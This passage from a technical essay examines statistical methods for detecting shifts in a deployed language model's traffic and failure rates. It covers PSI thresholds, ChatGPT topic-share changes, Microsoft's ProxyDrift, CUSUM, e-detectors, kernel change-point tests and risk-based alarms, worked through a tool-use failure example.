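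The thresholds may still work well enough in banking, where the risks of different groups are fairly close. According to du Pisanie and colleagues, default probabilities between 1% and 10% are common. Suppose one group of borrowers defaults 10% of the time and everyone else 2%. If the risky group grows from 1% to 5% of borrowers, the overall default rate rises from 2.08% to 2.4%, an increase of about 15%. In our example, tool-use prompts are 1,000 times as likely to fail as other prompts, so if their share grows from 1% to 5%, the overall failure rate becomes 4.6 times as high.

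### How sampling noise affects PSI

A developer computes PSI from samples, whose shares differ by chance even when traffic hasn't changed. Suppose the test sample has N prompts and the current sample has M. Write d for the difference s′ − s in one topic. When d is small, ln(s′/s) is nearly d/s, so the topic contributes about d²/s. With no real change, the average value of d² is s(1 − s)(1/N + 1/M). Dividing by s leaves (1 − s)(1/N + 1/M). The shares of all K topics sum to 1, so adding up these contributions gives

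average PSI with no change ≈ (1/N + 1/M)(K − 1)

The full distribution is approximately (1/N + 1/M) times a chi-square variable with K − 1 degrees of freedom. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) uses this result to check whether online experiments assigned users to groups at random.

With 20 topics and unchanged traffic, the average PSI is 0.38 for two samples of 100 prompts and 0.038 for two samples of 1,000. By the customary thresholds, the first value would be classified as a major shift and the second as stable. To limit false alarms to 5% per comparison, the developer would need a threshold of about 0.60 with samples of 100 but only 0.060 with samples of 1,000. The values for 100 are rough because the approximation is poor when topics contain only about five prompts each. If the topics are equally common, there is also about a one-in-five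 chance that one of the samples has no prompts for at least one topic, which makes PSI infinite.

Potgieter and colleagues simulated how sample size affects PSI for a scorecard with ten equally common categories. They assumed the bank knew the original shares exactly, and counted how often PSI reached 0.25.

| Current sample | No change | True PSI of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 borrowers | 23.6% | 54.6% |
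| 100 borrowers | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| 200 borrowers | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| 500 borrowers | 0.0% | 0.03% |

They interpret the low rates in the last column as missed changes. That seems a little unfair, since an accurate estimate of 0.1 should fall below the 0.25 threshold. But the table shows that the same shift can lead to opposite decisions depending on how many borrowers the bank samples.

Du Pisanie and colleagues recommend setting the PSI threshold by simulation rather than with the chi-square approximation. The analyst repeatedly draws a sample from the old shares, computes PSI each time, and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of the results exceed. Their version treats the old shares as exact, so a developer whose test sample is small should simulate both samples.

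*The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk* (Burakov and Sudjianto, 2026) proposes adding error bars to the PSI instead. In its weekly data on loan applications, the PSI spiked in April 2020, when lockdown reduced applications to as few as 82 in a week. A smaller rise began in May and persisted. The error bars were wide for the spike and narrow for the later rise, so Burakov and Sudjianto would act only on the later rise.

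They are right to distrust weeks with little data, but their rule of acting when the 95% interval excludes zero doesn't work when there are many topics. PSI can't be negative, and noise in each topic pushes it upwards. When nothing has changed, PSI divided by their standard error is roughly the square root of a chi-square variable with K − 1 degrees of freedom. The interval excludes zero when this ratio exceeds 1.96, which happens about 5% of the time with two topics, as intended, but more than 99.9% of the time with 20, so almost every comparison would produce a false alarm. The developer should compare PSI with the chi-square or simulated threshold instead.

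### The tool-use example

When tool use grows from 1% to 5% of traffic, PSI is

0.04 × ln(5/1) + (−0.04) × ln(95/99) = 0.064 + 0.002 = 0.066

By Lewis's thresholds this population is stable, yet the failure rate is 4.6 times as high as at launch and exceeds the bound. PSI would not reach 0.1 until tool use made up about 6.3% of traffic, or 0.25 until about 11%, when the model would be failing ten times as often as at launch. With the imperfect labelling model described earlier, the measured PSI would be only 0.029 if tool use grew to 5% of traffic.

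With two topics and 1,000 prompts in each sample, chance alone produces a PSI above 0.008 only 5% of the time, so the developer would know that traffic had changed. They could still dismiss the change by following the custom.

Sampling noise could even push the measured PSI over the threshold. Suppose the developer divides the other prompts into 19 topics, and all of them shrink by the same proportion. The true PSI is still 0.066, but with 1,000 prompts in each sample, noise adds about 0.04, so the measured PSI averages slightly more than 0.1. Larger samples would bring the average back below 0.1.

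The underlying problem is that PSI, like MMD, contains no information about failure rates. (A developer can use PSI to limit how far failures could rise in the worst case, but the limit depends on how risky the worst topic could be.)

Some alternatives make changes in small topics easier to notice. The review by du Pisanie and colleagues includes one that takes the largest relative change in any category, |s′ − s|/s. The relative change is 4 for tool use, or 400% growth, and 0.04 for cooking questions, which go from 5.0% to 5.2% of traffic. They caution that small categories can trigger this measure too easily, so it needs a large sample.

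Potgieter and colleagues propose that the analyst set a tolerance, the largest acceptable change in any share, and raise an alarm only when the data show that some share has changed by more. This separates changes that matter from those that are just detectable in a large sample. Their method requires the tolerance to be no larger than the smallest original share, which is one percentage point in our example. Growth in tool use to 5% clearly exceeds that. But the tolerance is the same for every topic, so a two-point rise in cooking questions would also trigger the alarm. A developer who knows something about the risks could set a small tolerance for tool use and a larger one for cooking.

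### A year of ChatGPT traffic

Real traffic can change much more than in our example. Chatterji and colleagues combine their 24 categories into seven topics and report how the shares of the main ones changed from July 2024 to July 2025. The table uses their rounded shares. Its last row, which combines self-expression with other and unknown messages, is 100% minus the sum of the other rows.

| Topic | July 2024 | A year later | Contribution to PSI |
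|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% | 0.049 |
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% | 0 |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% | 0.054 |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% | 0.061 |
| Multimedia | 2% | 7% | 0.063 |
| Everything else | 7% | 11% | 0.018 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.245 |

The total is just below 0.25, the level at which a bank would consider rebuilding its scorecard. Rounding could change which side of that threshold it falls on. If multimedia's share had actually risen from 1.6% to 7%, with the remainder adjusted to match, PSI would be 0.258. Sampling noise is negligible because the study sampled tens of thousands of messages a month. A developer would have little reason to re-evaluate at 0.258 but not at 0.245.

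PSI also depends on how finely the developer divides the traffic. Splitting a topic cannot reduce the true PSI and usually increases it. With all 24 original categories, the PSI for the same year of traffic would very likely exceed 0.25. Any fixed threshold therefore applies only to a particular set of topics.

The study doesn't report failure rates by topic, so readers can't calculate from it whether ChatGPT became more or less reliable. The shift in traffic has a PSI of 0.245 regardless of which topics the failures occurred in. If all failures had occurred in technical help, at a constant rate, the shift would have cut the overall failure rate by 58%. If they had all occurred in multimedia, also at a constant rate, it would have made the overall rate 3.5 times as high.

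Comparing only two dates also hides what happened in between. Multimedia's share rose sharply in April 2025 after OpenAI released new image-generation features, then fell, but stayed above its earlier level. A developer that compared shares once a year would have missed the peak. Chatterji and colleagues also suggest that the share of technical help may have fallen because programming moved to other software that reaches the models through OpenAI's API, which their sample excludes. If a bound covers all uses of a model, the developer has to measure shares across all the products that use it.

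### Microsoft's ProxyDrift

In August 2026, Levit, Ledgard and colleagues at Microsoft described a larger system of labels, called ProxyDrift, in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*. They built it for an office software suite with hundreds of millions of users, whose messages and documents they generally can't inspect. After each session, a model inside the protected system labels the interaction, and only the labels leave that system.

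ProxyDrift describes each request along 21 dimensions. A model assigns 17 of them, including the user's intent, the subject, the tone, and the type of document requested. Ordinary software measures the other four: character count, word count, language, and the types of attached material. Many dimensions include an "Other" or "Unknown" value for requests that don't fit the scheme. None of the 21 records which tools the deployed model can use, and embeddings of users' text also omit this information.

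To compare a test set with traffic, Levit and colleagues compute the Jensen–Shannon distance for each dimension. This is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence in bits. They then correct for chance by shuffling the test set's shares among the categories 50,000 times and averaging the resulting distances. The alignment score is

alignment = 1 − actual distance / average shuffled distance

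with negative values set to zero. A score of 1 means that the shares are identical, and 0 means that the test set matches traffic no better than a random rearrangement of its own shares.

Levit and colleagues calculate an overall score by averaging the dimensions, using weights chosen by experts. They reduce the weight of any dimension that largely repeats another, so that several similar measures of tone, for instance, don't dominate the score. They call scores below one third bad and scores of at least two thirds good.

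The chance correction doesn't account for sampling noise, because it moves whole shares between categories, whereas the permutation test for embeddings moves individual prompts between samples. The correction also depends on how evenly traffic is spread, so the same growth in tool use can count as good alignment or as the worst possible result. If we treat tool use and everything else as two categories, comparing the original test sample with traffic after launch gives an alignment of 0.79, which counts as good. If we instead divide everything else into 19 equal topics, all 20 topics have 5% of traffic after launch. Shuffling the test sample's shares then doesn't change the distance, so the alignment is exactly zero.

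Levit and colleagues applied the score to requests to create Excel files, using a week of traffic from April 2026. Microsoft's existing test set, assembled by hand over the life of the product, had an alignment of 0.284. The researchers drew about 1,000 new sets of labels from the statistics of real traffic, preserving relationships between dimensions, such as which intents go with which kinds of output. A model turns such labels into written requests. The rebuilt set had an alignment of 0.917, and a simpler version that drew each dimension separately reached 0.897. High scores are expected here, since both methods take their shares from the same traffic they are compared with.

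A model graded the quality of the Excel system's work on a scale from 1 to 5. Average accuracy fell from 4.29 on the old test set to 3.71 on the rebuilt one, and reliability fell from 3.85 to 3.44. Levit and colleagues conclude that the old set made the system look better than it was. I find that plausible, but the sets differ in more than their topic shares, because a model wrote the new requests and people put together the old ones. Testing the system on real requests reweighted to match traffic would give a cleaner comparison.

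Levit and colleagues also had to revise the labels. To check them, they had a model write requests from known labels and had the labelling model classify those requests. After they merged confusing categories and rewrote definitions, the average mismatch fell from 0.282 to 0.158 on a scale from 0 to 1. The labelling model still tended to classify rare emotions as neutral. A similar tendency with rare uses would hide the kind of small topic that matters in our example.

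The experiment compares a test set with traffic. The old set was designed to cover the product's functions rather than to match how often people used them, so its poor alignment with traffic doesn't show how much traffic had changed over time. The grades measure average quality, and they could fall from 4.29 to 3.71 without any change in the rate of failures as rare as one in 100,000.

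## Continuous monitoring: false alarms against detection delay

The comparisons in the last two sections each test a single batch of traffic. After launch, prompts keep arriving and the developer has to keep testing, which changes how often false alarms occur.

### Why a repeated 5% test fails

Suppose the developer compares each day's prompts with the test sample and raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 5%. Even if traffic never changes, each day has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, in the first month and 99% within 90 days. The developer should expect about 18 false alarms a year for as long as monitoring continues. Lowering the threshold to 0.1% would only space them out, to about one every 1,000 days.

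The daily comparisons aren't fully independent, because they all use the same test sample. If that sample happened to contain slightly too little tool use, all later traffic will seem to have slightly too much, and this developer will get more than 18 false alarms a year.

Daily tests also waste evidence because each one ignores the data from earlier days. If a small rise in tool use falls just short of significance every day for a week, no alarm sounds, even though the seven days together would be convincing.

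### The CUSUM recursion

Sequential change-point tests avoid both problems by carrying evidence forward from one prompt to the next. The classic one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection. It needs two distributions, the old one p and a specific new one q. After each prompt x, the developer updates a score S:

S_n = max(0, S_{n−1} + ln(q(x_n)/p(x_n)))

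In our example, p says that 1% of prompts involve tool use and q says that 5% do. A tool-use prompt is five times as likely under q, so it adds ln 5, or 1.609, to the score. Any other prompt is slightly less likely under q, so it adds ln(95/99), or −0.041. A short run might go like this:

| Prompts | Kind | Change in score | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Other | None, already at zero | 0 |
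| 3 | Tool use | +1.61 | 1.61 |
| 4–23 | Other | −0.82 | 0.78 |
| 24 | Tool use | +1.61 | 2.39 |
| 25–34 | Other | −0.41 | 1.98 |
| 35 | Tool use | +1.61 | 3.59 |

One tool-use prompt raises the score by as much as about 39 other prompts lower it. When tool use makes up 1% of traffic, there are about 99 other prompts for each tool-use prompt, so the score keeps returning to zero. At 5% there are only 19, so the score climbs.

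Without the floor at zero, the score would fall by an average of 0.025 per prompt before the change, reaching about −25,000 after a million prompts. Once tool use grew, the score would take about 600,000 prompts to get back to zero.

The developer raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold h. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, prove that setting h to ln A guarantees an average run length of at least A. For an average of one false alarm per 100 million prompts, or one every 100 days at a million prompts a day, h is 18.4.

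### How short the delay can be

After tool use grows to 5%, the score rises by an average of

0.05 × 1.609 − 0.95 × 0.041 = 0.041

per prompt. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new distribution from the old one, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Call it D. A score that gains D per prompt takes about h/D prompts to reach h, so

detection delay ≈ ln A / D

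In our example this is 18.4/0.041, or about 450 prompts. At a million prompts a day, they arrive in under 40 seconds and would produce about 0.02 failures on average, so the alarm would almost certainly sound before the first extra failure.

No other method can have a much shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. Lorden proved in 1971 that, as A grows, the worst-case average delay of any method with average run length A is at least about ln A / D. The worst case covers both when the change happens and which prompts came before it. Moustakides showed in 1986 that CUSUM achieves the smallest possible worst-case delay when its threshold is set to make the average run length exactly A.

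Because the delay depends on the logarithm of A, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only ln 10/0.041, or 56 prompts, to the delay. The developer could even limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. According to *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020), the delay then grows with the logarithm of the time monitored divided by that chance. For a 5% chance and a change after one year, the delay is roughly 550 prompts instead of 450.

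The formula holds in the limit of large A and overstates the delay when A is small. Shin and colleagues simulated a stream of zeros and ones in which the share of ones rose from 50% to 60%, with an average run length of 500. The formula gives a delay of 309 observations, but CUSUM with an exact threshold had a worst-case average delay of 91. An exact calculation for the tool-use example lowers h from 18.4 to 14.2 and the delay to about 330 prompts.

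### What this delay assumes

To set up this CUSUM, the developer had to know that tool use would grow to exactly 5%. At other shares the score rises at a different rate, and it rises on average only when tool use exceeds 2.5% of traffic. That happens to suit our example, because growth to 2% is harmless and the failure rate reaches the tolerance of 3 in 100,000 at a share of about 2.9%. But at 2.9% the score would rise so slowly that detection would take about 2,800 prompts, compared with about 1,500 if the developer had set q to 2.9% instead of 5%. I think the smallest harmful share is usually the best choice for q, because larger changes are easy to detect anyway.

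The calculation also assumes perfect topic labels. With the imperfect labelling model from the last section, D falls to 0.017 and the delay rises to about 1,100 prompts.

The assumption most likely to fail is that prompts are independent. Twelve tool-use prompts in a row add 19.3 to the score, enough to raise the alarm even if the score starts at zero. If prompts were independent and 1% involved tool use, such a run would almost never happen, but one user asking a model to reorganise a folder could easily produce it in a minute.

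### When the developer does not know what will change

The developer may not know which topic will grow, or may have no topic labels. Several methods compare recent prompts with a reference without specifying q.

Online kernel tests apply MMD to a stream of embeddings. *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (Jiang and Bodenham, 2026) describes several. The Scan B-statistic compares a fixed-size block of recent observations with several blocks from before monitoring began and averages the results. Online kernel CUSUM tries recent windows of many lengths and uses the one with the strongest evidence of a change. NEWMA, which doesn't need to store past data, keeps two running averages of the stream, one of which discounts old data faster, and raises an alarm when they diverge.

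All of these methods require choosing how much to rely on past data. A long window gives a stable estimate, but it still contains mostly old prompts after a change. A short window reacts faster but is noisier. *High-Dimensional Robust Change-Point Detection via Angular Kernel Statistics* (2026) reports short delays with windows of only ten observations, provided the signal is strong. Growth in tool use isn't a strong signal, because even after tool-use prompts reach 5% of traffic, 60% of ten-prompt windows contain none. Jiang and Bodenham instead adjust the reliance on past data automatically, reducing it when new observations stop resembling recent ones.

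Based on the earlier calculation, a kernel test might need around 12,500 prompts to detect tool use growing from 1% to 5%, nearly 30 times as many as CUSUM needs. A service that receives a million prompts a day would still collect that many in only 18 minutes, but one that receives 1,000 a day would need almost two weeks.

#### Setting the threshold accurately

The threshold is harder to set for these tests than for CUSUM. Suppose the developer tests a sliding window of the last 25 prompts after every new prompt. Consecutive windows share 24 prompts. If the first window passes, the second probably will too, so the second test's chance of a false alarm is lower than the nominal level by an unknown amount. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, found that false-alarm rates can be orders of magnitude below the intended one. They argue that such a detector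 is also slower than it needs to be.

In *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021) set the threshold by simulation. They repeatedly draw a short stream from the reference data and compare it, one window at a time, with the rest of that data. At the first step, they choose the threshold that a fraction α of the streams exceed. They then discard those streams and choose a new threshold for the remaining streams at the next step, repeating this until every observation in the window has been through as many tests as it can. After that, the threshold stays constant. The resulting detector has the same chance α of a false alarm at every step, and an average run length of 1/α.

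On artificial data with targets between 128 and 1,024 observations, the actual average run lengths were within about 1% of the target. Two older detectors typically missed the target by 15% to 25%. One of them had average run lengths about 30% above a target of 128 and 30% below a target of 1,024, so a developer couldn't have corrected it with a fixed adjustment. With the same kernel distance and false-alarm rate, the new thresholds detected changes about as quickly as the old ones.

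Cobb and colleagues also tested their method on tissue scans. The reference scans came from three hospitals, and all scans after the change came from a fourth. With a target average run length of 5,000 scans, the actual average was 4,949, and the average detection delay was 53 scans. This result is impressive, but the change affected every scan, while 96% of the traffic in our example is the same as before.

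The run lengths are also far too short for a busy language model. At a million prompts a day, an average run length of 5,000 means 200 false alarms a day. Raising the average to 100 million would require simulating an event that has a one in 100 million chance of happening at each step. The tissue experiment used 100,000 simulated streams for a chance of one in 5,000, so the same precision here would take two billion streams. Testing only once every 10,000 prompts would reduce the number of streams to about 200,000, but could delay detection by up to 14 more minutes.

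#### Backward confidence sequences

Sometimes the developer doesn't know the old distribution either, perhaps because they had to delete the test sample. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, compare the stream with its own past. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each observation, with a stated probability, such as 95%, that all of them contain the true value. After each prompt, the developer computes one sequence forwards from the start of monitoring and another backwards from the latest prompt. If the true share of prompts that involve tool use has been constant, both sequences should contain it and therefore overlap. The developer raises an alarm when they don't.

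If each sequence fails with probability α, the average run length is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2. The delay is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the change, so a change half as large takes about four times as long to detect. In one illustrative run, the mean of a stream of normally distributed values rose by 0.4 standard deviations after 800 observations, and the alarm came 464 observations later. For a CUSUM set to the correct means, Lorden's formula gives a delay of about 170 observations, even with an average run length of a million. The single run may have been unlucky, but not knowing the old and new means clearly lengthens the delay. The kernel version of the method also takes a lot of computation, because the total work grows with the cube of the number of observations.

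#### E-detectors

The methods above generally assume that prompts before the change are independent and come from one fixed distribution. E-detectors, which Shin and colleagues introduced, drop both conditions. They describe the idea in terms of gambling. A gambler stakes a new dollar at every prompt, betting that tool use has risen above a ceiling the developer considers normal. Each prompt multiplies all the money in play by a factor L, and the odds are such that L averages at most 1 while tool use stays below the ceiling. The gambler's wealth is

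M_n = L_n × (M_{n−1} + 1)

and the developer raises an alarm when it reaches A.

The gambler stakes one dollar per prompt, so if the bets are fair or worse, the gambler's average wealth at the alarm can't exceed the average number of prompts seen by then. Since the wealth at the alarm is at least A, the average run length to a false alarm is also at least A.

Suppose the developer knows that tool use moves between 0.5% and 2% over a normal week. They can set the ceiling at 2% and bet on a rise to 5%. L is then 5/2 for a tool-use prompt and 95/98 for any other. The divergence between 5% and 2% is 0.016 nats, so the delay is about 1,100 prompts instead of 450, but the false-alarm guarantee holds however tool use moves below the ceiling. If the developer doesn't know how far tool use will rise, they can average the wealth of many gamblers who bet on different sizes of rise, and the guarantee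 still holds.

Shin and colleagues applied this to eight seasons of results from the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose form varied with injuries and line-ups. They set the average run length to at least 1,000 games, or more than 12 seasons. Using the points difference in each game, their main detector raised an alarm in March 2015, during LeBron James's first season back with the team. A CUSUM version with the same threshold raised one in February 2016. Both have the same guarantee on false alarms, but the CUSUM version uses only the starting point with the strongest evidence, while the main detector adds up the evidence for all starting points.

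In their simulation with zeros and ones, a method that estimated the share of ones after the change from the data had a worst average delay of 124 observations, compared with 91 for CUSUM set to the true share. The main e-detector also performed well, and it detected changes close to observation 500 faster than CUSUM did.

### What breaks calibration in real traffic

Daily and weekly cycles are probably the most common cause of false alarms. Suppose tool use averages 1% of traffic over a week but reaches 3% on weekday mornings, when office software sends its scheduled jobs. The CUSUM set for 5% would then climb by 0.008 per prompt and raise an alarm within about three minutes, every weekday. The failure rate really is higher on those mornings, but the weekly average hasn't changed, so the alarms are false if the bound describes a whole week's traffic.

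The developer can compare each period with the same hours in the test sample, but only if that sample covers several full weeks. They can also wait for a full week of prompts before each comparison, which removes the weekly cycle but can delay an alarm by a week. Otherwise, they can use an e-detector with a ceiling of 3%, above the normal peak, but it won't detect a permanent rise to 2.9%, which is roughly the tolerance.

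#### Bursts and repeated prompts

One customer can send thousands of related prompts in an hour, and a faulty program can send the same prompt repeatedly. If prompts arrive in groups of ten near-copies, random error is about three times as large as the developer assumed. As a result, a threshold that should give a false alarm every 100 days may give one every day.

An e-detector doesn't solve this. Its guarantee holds only if the chance that the next prompt involves tool use, given all the earlier prompts, stays below the ceiling. After eleven tool-use prompts from one session, the chance that the twelfth also involves tool use is far above 2%.

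Sampling one prompt per conversation, or per customer per hour, removes most bursts from the monitor. But a failure-rate bound has to account for every prompt. If one customer sends 10,000 tool-use prompts, the model has 10,000 chances to fail, even if only one of those prompts is sampled. The developer should use this sample to decide whether usage has changed broadly, and separately track the share of all traffic that comes from the largest customers.

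It's better to set the threshold by replaying whole days or weeks of earlier traffic in their original order and counting the false alarms, because shuffling individual prompts would hide all these patterns. But a month of recorded traffic is too short to confirm that false alarms will come only once every 100 days.

#### Gradual change

Some developers compare each week with the previous one to keep the reference up to date. This can miss steady growth. If tool use rises from 1% to 5% of traffic over a year at a constant growth rate, it grows by about 3% a week. A monitor that labels 70,000 prompts a week would count about 700 tool-use prompts in the first week and 722 in the next, while chance alone produces differences of about 38. Tool use would pass 2.9% of traffic after eight months without any one week looking unusual.

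NEWMA has a similar weakness, because both of its running averages gradually discount the oldest prompts. Cobb and colleagues keep the reference fixed because they want to detect departures from the data on which a model was trained. A failure-rate bound also needs a fixed reference, since it is based on the original test sample rather than last week's traffic. A sliding reference is still useful for noticing sudden events, as long as the developer also compares current prompts with the test sample.

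### Context-aware drift detection

Cycles raise the wider problem of expected differences. Cobb and Van Looveren give the example of a model that identifies animals in photographs. Its reference set contains both day and night images, so any batch taken at night will differ from the reference, and a test for equality will raise an alarm every night. Grading the model's answers wouldn't avoid this, because its accuracy may also fall predictably in the dark.

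In context-aware drift detection, the developer chooses a context variable, such as the time of day, and tests only for differences that a change in context can't explain. A batch with more night images than the reference doesn't count as drift for that reason alone, but it does if its night images look different from earlier ones. The proposed version compares the data using kernels, so it also works with contexts that vary continuously.

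For prompts, hour and weekday are natural contexts. Adding customer identity would stop a new contract from setting off an alarm, but it could also hide a change that raises the failure rate. Suppose a customer that sends only tool-use prompts grows from 1% to 5% of traffic, making the failure rate 4.6 times as high. If each customer's prompts look the same as before, the change in customers explains the whole difference, and the test raises no alarm. A context-aware test checks only for changes that the context doesn't explain, whereas the bound depends on the total mix of prompts. I would therefore limit the context to regular cycles that average out over the period the bound covers. The test sample also has to include every context, since the developer has nothing to compare with prompts from a new one.

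### Choosing the average run length

The developer can choose A by comparing the cost of false alarms with the cost of delay. Let c be the cost of a false alarm, d the cost of each prompt that arrives between a harmful change and its detection, and r the number of harmful changes per prompt. False alarms cost c/A per prompt on average. Each harmful change costs d × ln A / D, so the total cost per prompt is

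c/A + r × d × ln A / D

Setting the derivative with respect to A to zero gives −c/A² + rd/(DA) = 0, and therefore

A = cD/(rd)

The best average run length before a false alarm is longer when false alarms waste a lot of resources or changes are easy to detect, and shorter when harmful changes are frequent or severe.

Suppose a false alarm costs $5,000 of staff time, a failure costs $100, and one harmful change occurs per 100 million prompts. The growth in tool use adds 4 failures per 100,000 prompts, so d is $0.004. With D at 0.041, the best A is about five trillion prompts, or 14,000 years of traffic. Such a large A is worthwhile because raising it from 100 million to five trillion adds only about 260 prompts to the delay, or about a dollar in extra failures, and avoids a $5,000 false alarm every 100 days.

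Nobody knows r well, but an error by a factor of ten changes A by a factor of ten and the delay by only 56 prompts. This weakens Cobb and Van Looveren's objection to overly cautious thresholds, at least for a large service and a change that is easy to detect. In our example, the simple threshold of 18.4 makes the average run length about 70 times longer than intended but adds only about 100 prompts to the delay.

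The objection is stronger when the signal is weak. If D were only 0.0001 and each failure cost $10,000, the best A would be about 125 million prompts and the delay about 186,000 prompts, or four and a half hours. About seven extra failures would occur in that time, costing about $75,000, so an unnecessarily high threshold would be expensive.

All these calculations assume that false alarms happen by chance. At an average run length of 14,000 years, almost every false alarm would instead come from a burst, a cycle or a labelling error. The developer would gain more from fixing those than from adjusting the threshold.

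### When investigation takes longer than detection

After an alarm, somebody has to read a sample of prompts, find out what changed and decide whether the bound still holds. If this takes three days at a million prompts a day, growth in tool use causes about 120 extra failures in that time. The 450 prompts that arrive before CUSUM detects the change cause about 0.02 extra failures. Even a kernel test that needed 12,500 prompts would raise that to only about half a failure.

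If investigations take the same time after every alarm, that time doesn't change the formula for A, because it adds a fixed amount of harm to each harmful change. But false alarms occupy the people who would investigate real ones. If an investigation takes three days and false alarms come every four, a real alarm will often have to wait, which is another reason to prefer a long average run length. The developer can also reduce the harm, for example by having tool-use tests ready to run or by requiring users to confirm deletions until the investigation is over.

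Statistical delay matters more when the monitor checks few prompts. A service with 1,000 prompts a day needs 11 hours to collect 450. A large service that can label only 1,000 of its million daily prompts needs just as long, but it receives about 450,000 prompts in that time and has 18 extra failures. Labelling ten times as many would reduce the delay to about an hour and the extra failures to about two.

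## Raising an alarm only when failures increase

After a drift alarm, someone still has to find out whether the change matters. The developer could instead directly test the failure rate that the bound describes, by grading a sample of deployment responses, and re-evaluate only when that rate has clearly risen past a tolerance.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) argue in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that an alarm should mean that a chosen measure of harm has risen by more than an amount fixed in advance. They say that distributions change constantly in practice and that models often still work well. In one of their examples, a classifier separates two groups that barely overlap. If one group's share falls from 70% to 30%, the data look very different, but the classifier still works well, so an alarm would cause needless delay and expense.

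They don't estimate what proportion of shifts is harmless. If most are, staff who investigate every drift alarm will waste much of their time and may stop taking alarms seriously.

Counting failures also covers causes that prompt monitors miss, such as new tool access, a faulty model update or a broken search tool. The developer doesn't have to guess which topics are risky. I think this is the best argument for raising an alarm only when failures increase, because any list of topics or choice of embedding can leave something out.

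### An upper limit, a lower limit and a tolerance

The test works for any risk, meaning the average of a loss with a fixed maximum. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the risk is the failure rate. The null hypothesis is that R_T ≤ R_S + ε, where R_S is the risk before launch, R_T is the risk in deployment and ε is the tolerance.

Before launch, the developer computes U, an upper limit on R_S that has at most a δ_S chance of being too low. For our developer, U is the failure-rate bound.

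After launch, the developer grades responses as they arrive and keeps updating L, a lower limit on R_T. Because they check L after every response, it has to come from a confidence sequence, so that the probability of it ever being too high is at most δ_T. The alarm sounds when

L > U + ε

If the risk hasn't risen beyond the tolerance, an alarm can occur only when U is too low or L is too high. So the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T, however long monitoring lasts and whatever kind of shift occurs.

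The developer can again use gamblers to compute L. For each possible risk m, a gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the true risk is higher than m. After a response with loss Z, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ(Z − m), where λ is a stake chosen before the response is graded. If the true risk is m or less, the bets are fair or worse, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ_T is at most δ_T. The developer rules out every m whose gambler's wealth reaches 1/δ_T, and L is the lowest value that remains.

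This version assumes the risk is constant after launch. For drifting traffic, Podkopaev and Ramdas use another confidence sequence, which tracks the average risk since monitoring began. That average can hide a late change. Suppose the failure rate is 1.1 in 100,000 for a year, then jumps to 5.1 in 100,000 when tool use grows to 5% of traffic. The average since launch takes another 11 months to pass 3 in 100,000, even if the developer sees every failure. To avoid this delay, the developer can start a new test at every prompt and raise an alarm when any test does. The average run length is then at least 1/δ, where δ is the false-alarm probability of each test.

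### Experiments with large changes

Podkopaev and Ramdas first simulated two overlapping groups, with 1,000 labelled examples from before the shift and a tolerance of 5 percentage points. The upper limit from those examples was about 2.5 percentage points above the observed error rate. They then drew up to 2,000 examples from each of 20 shifted mixes of the groups and repeated this 250 times. The more a shift hurt accuracy, the fewer examples the test needed, and the gambling limits performed best.

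They also trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on distorted ones, with an alarm set to go off if its error rate rose by 10 percentage points. Only moving the digits sideways consistently raised the alarm, though to a person it seems the mildest distortion. In another test, a model gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and they measured risk as the share of sets that left out the correct label. They added three levels of fog to the photographs, and only the thickest consistently raised this risk by more than the 5 points they tolerated.

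For comparison, they ran a monitor that tests for any departure from identically distributed data, using a score based on the model's errors. It responded similarly to harmless and harmful slow drift, and it reliably detected only sudden changes. This supports their view that a monitor should test for increased risk directly.

But all these changes are much larger than the ones that matter to our developer. A tolerance of 5 percentage points is more than 1,000 times the bound of 3 in 100,000.

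### Monitoring without labels

The test needs somebody to establish whether a response was a failure, which can take time. For example, a user may not notice a deleted file for weeks. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow labels to arrive late, but this delays the alarm.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses predicted errors instead. A second model, trained on labelled data, predicts the size of the main model's error on each input. These predictions don't have to be accurate, as long as they are usually higher for inputs with large errors than for inputs with small ones.

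They then use more labelled data to choose two cut-offs. One defines a large true error, and the other is the predicted error above which the monitor flags an input. Among the pairs for which fewer than 20% of flags are mistaken, they choose the one that catches the largest share of large errors. After launch, the monitor takes the share of inputs it has flagged, subtracts the share it flagged by mistake in the labelled data, and compares upper and lower limits as before.

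The subtraction works only if mistaken flags don't become more common after launch. Amoukou and colleagues found that this held in about half of the shifts they tested. In the rest, the increase was often below one percentage point.

They tested the method on tabular data such as house prices and bicycle rentals, removing part of the data before training and gradually reintroducing it later. The monitor detected 83% of the shifts that it would have detected with true labels, and 11% of its alarms were false. When they put predicted errors straight into the original test instead, it detected 67% of these shifts, and 41% of its alarms were false. They also trained models on census data from one state and used them in other states and years. There, the monitor detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. Using the predicted errors directly in the original test detected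 1% of harmful shifts.

These are good results for such weak predictions, but the method doesn't suit failures as rare as ours. An excess of one percentage point is over 300 times the bound. A clean test also contains no failures for the second model to learn from. Suppose it somehow learned that tool use is risky and flagged every tool-use prompt. About 999 in 1,000 of those flags would be mistaken, so as tool use grew, mistaken flags would rise from about 1% to 5% of traffic, which breaks the assumption. The alarm would be right only by chance, because it would also sound if all the extra tool use were harmless.

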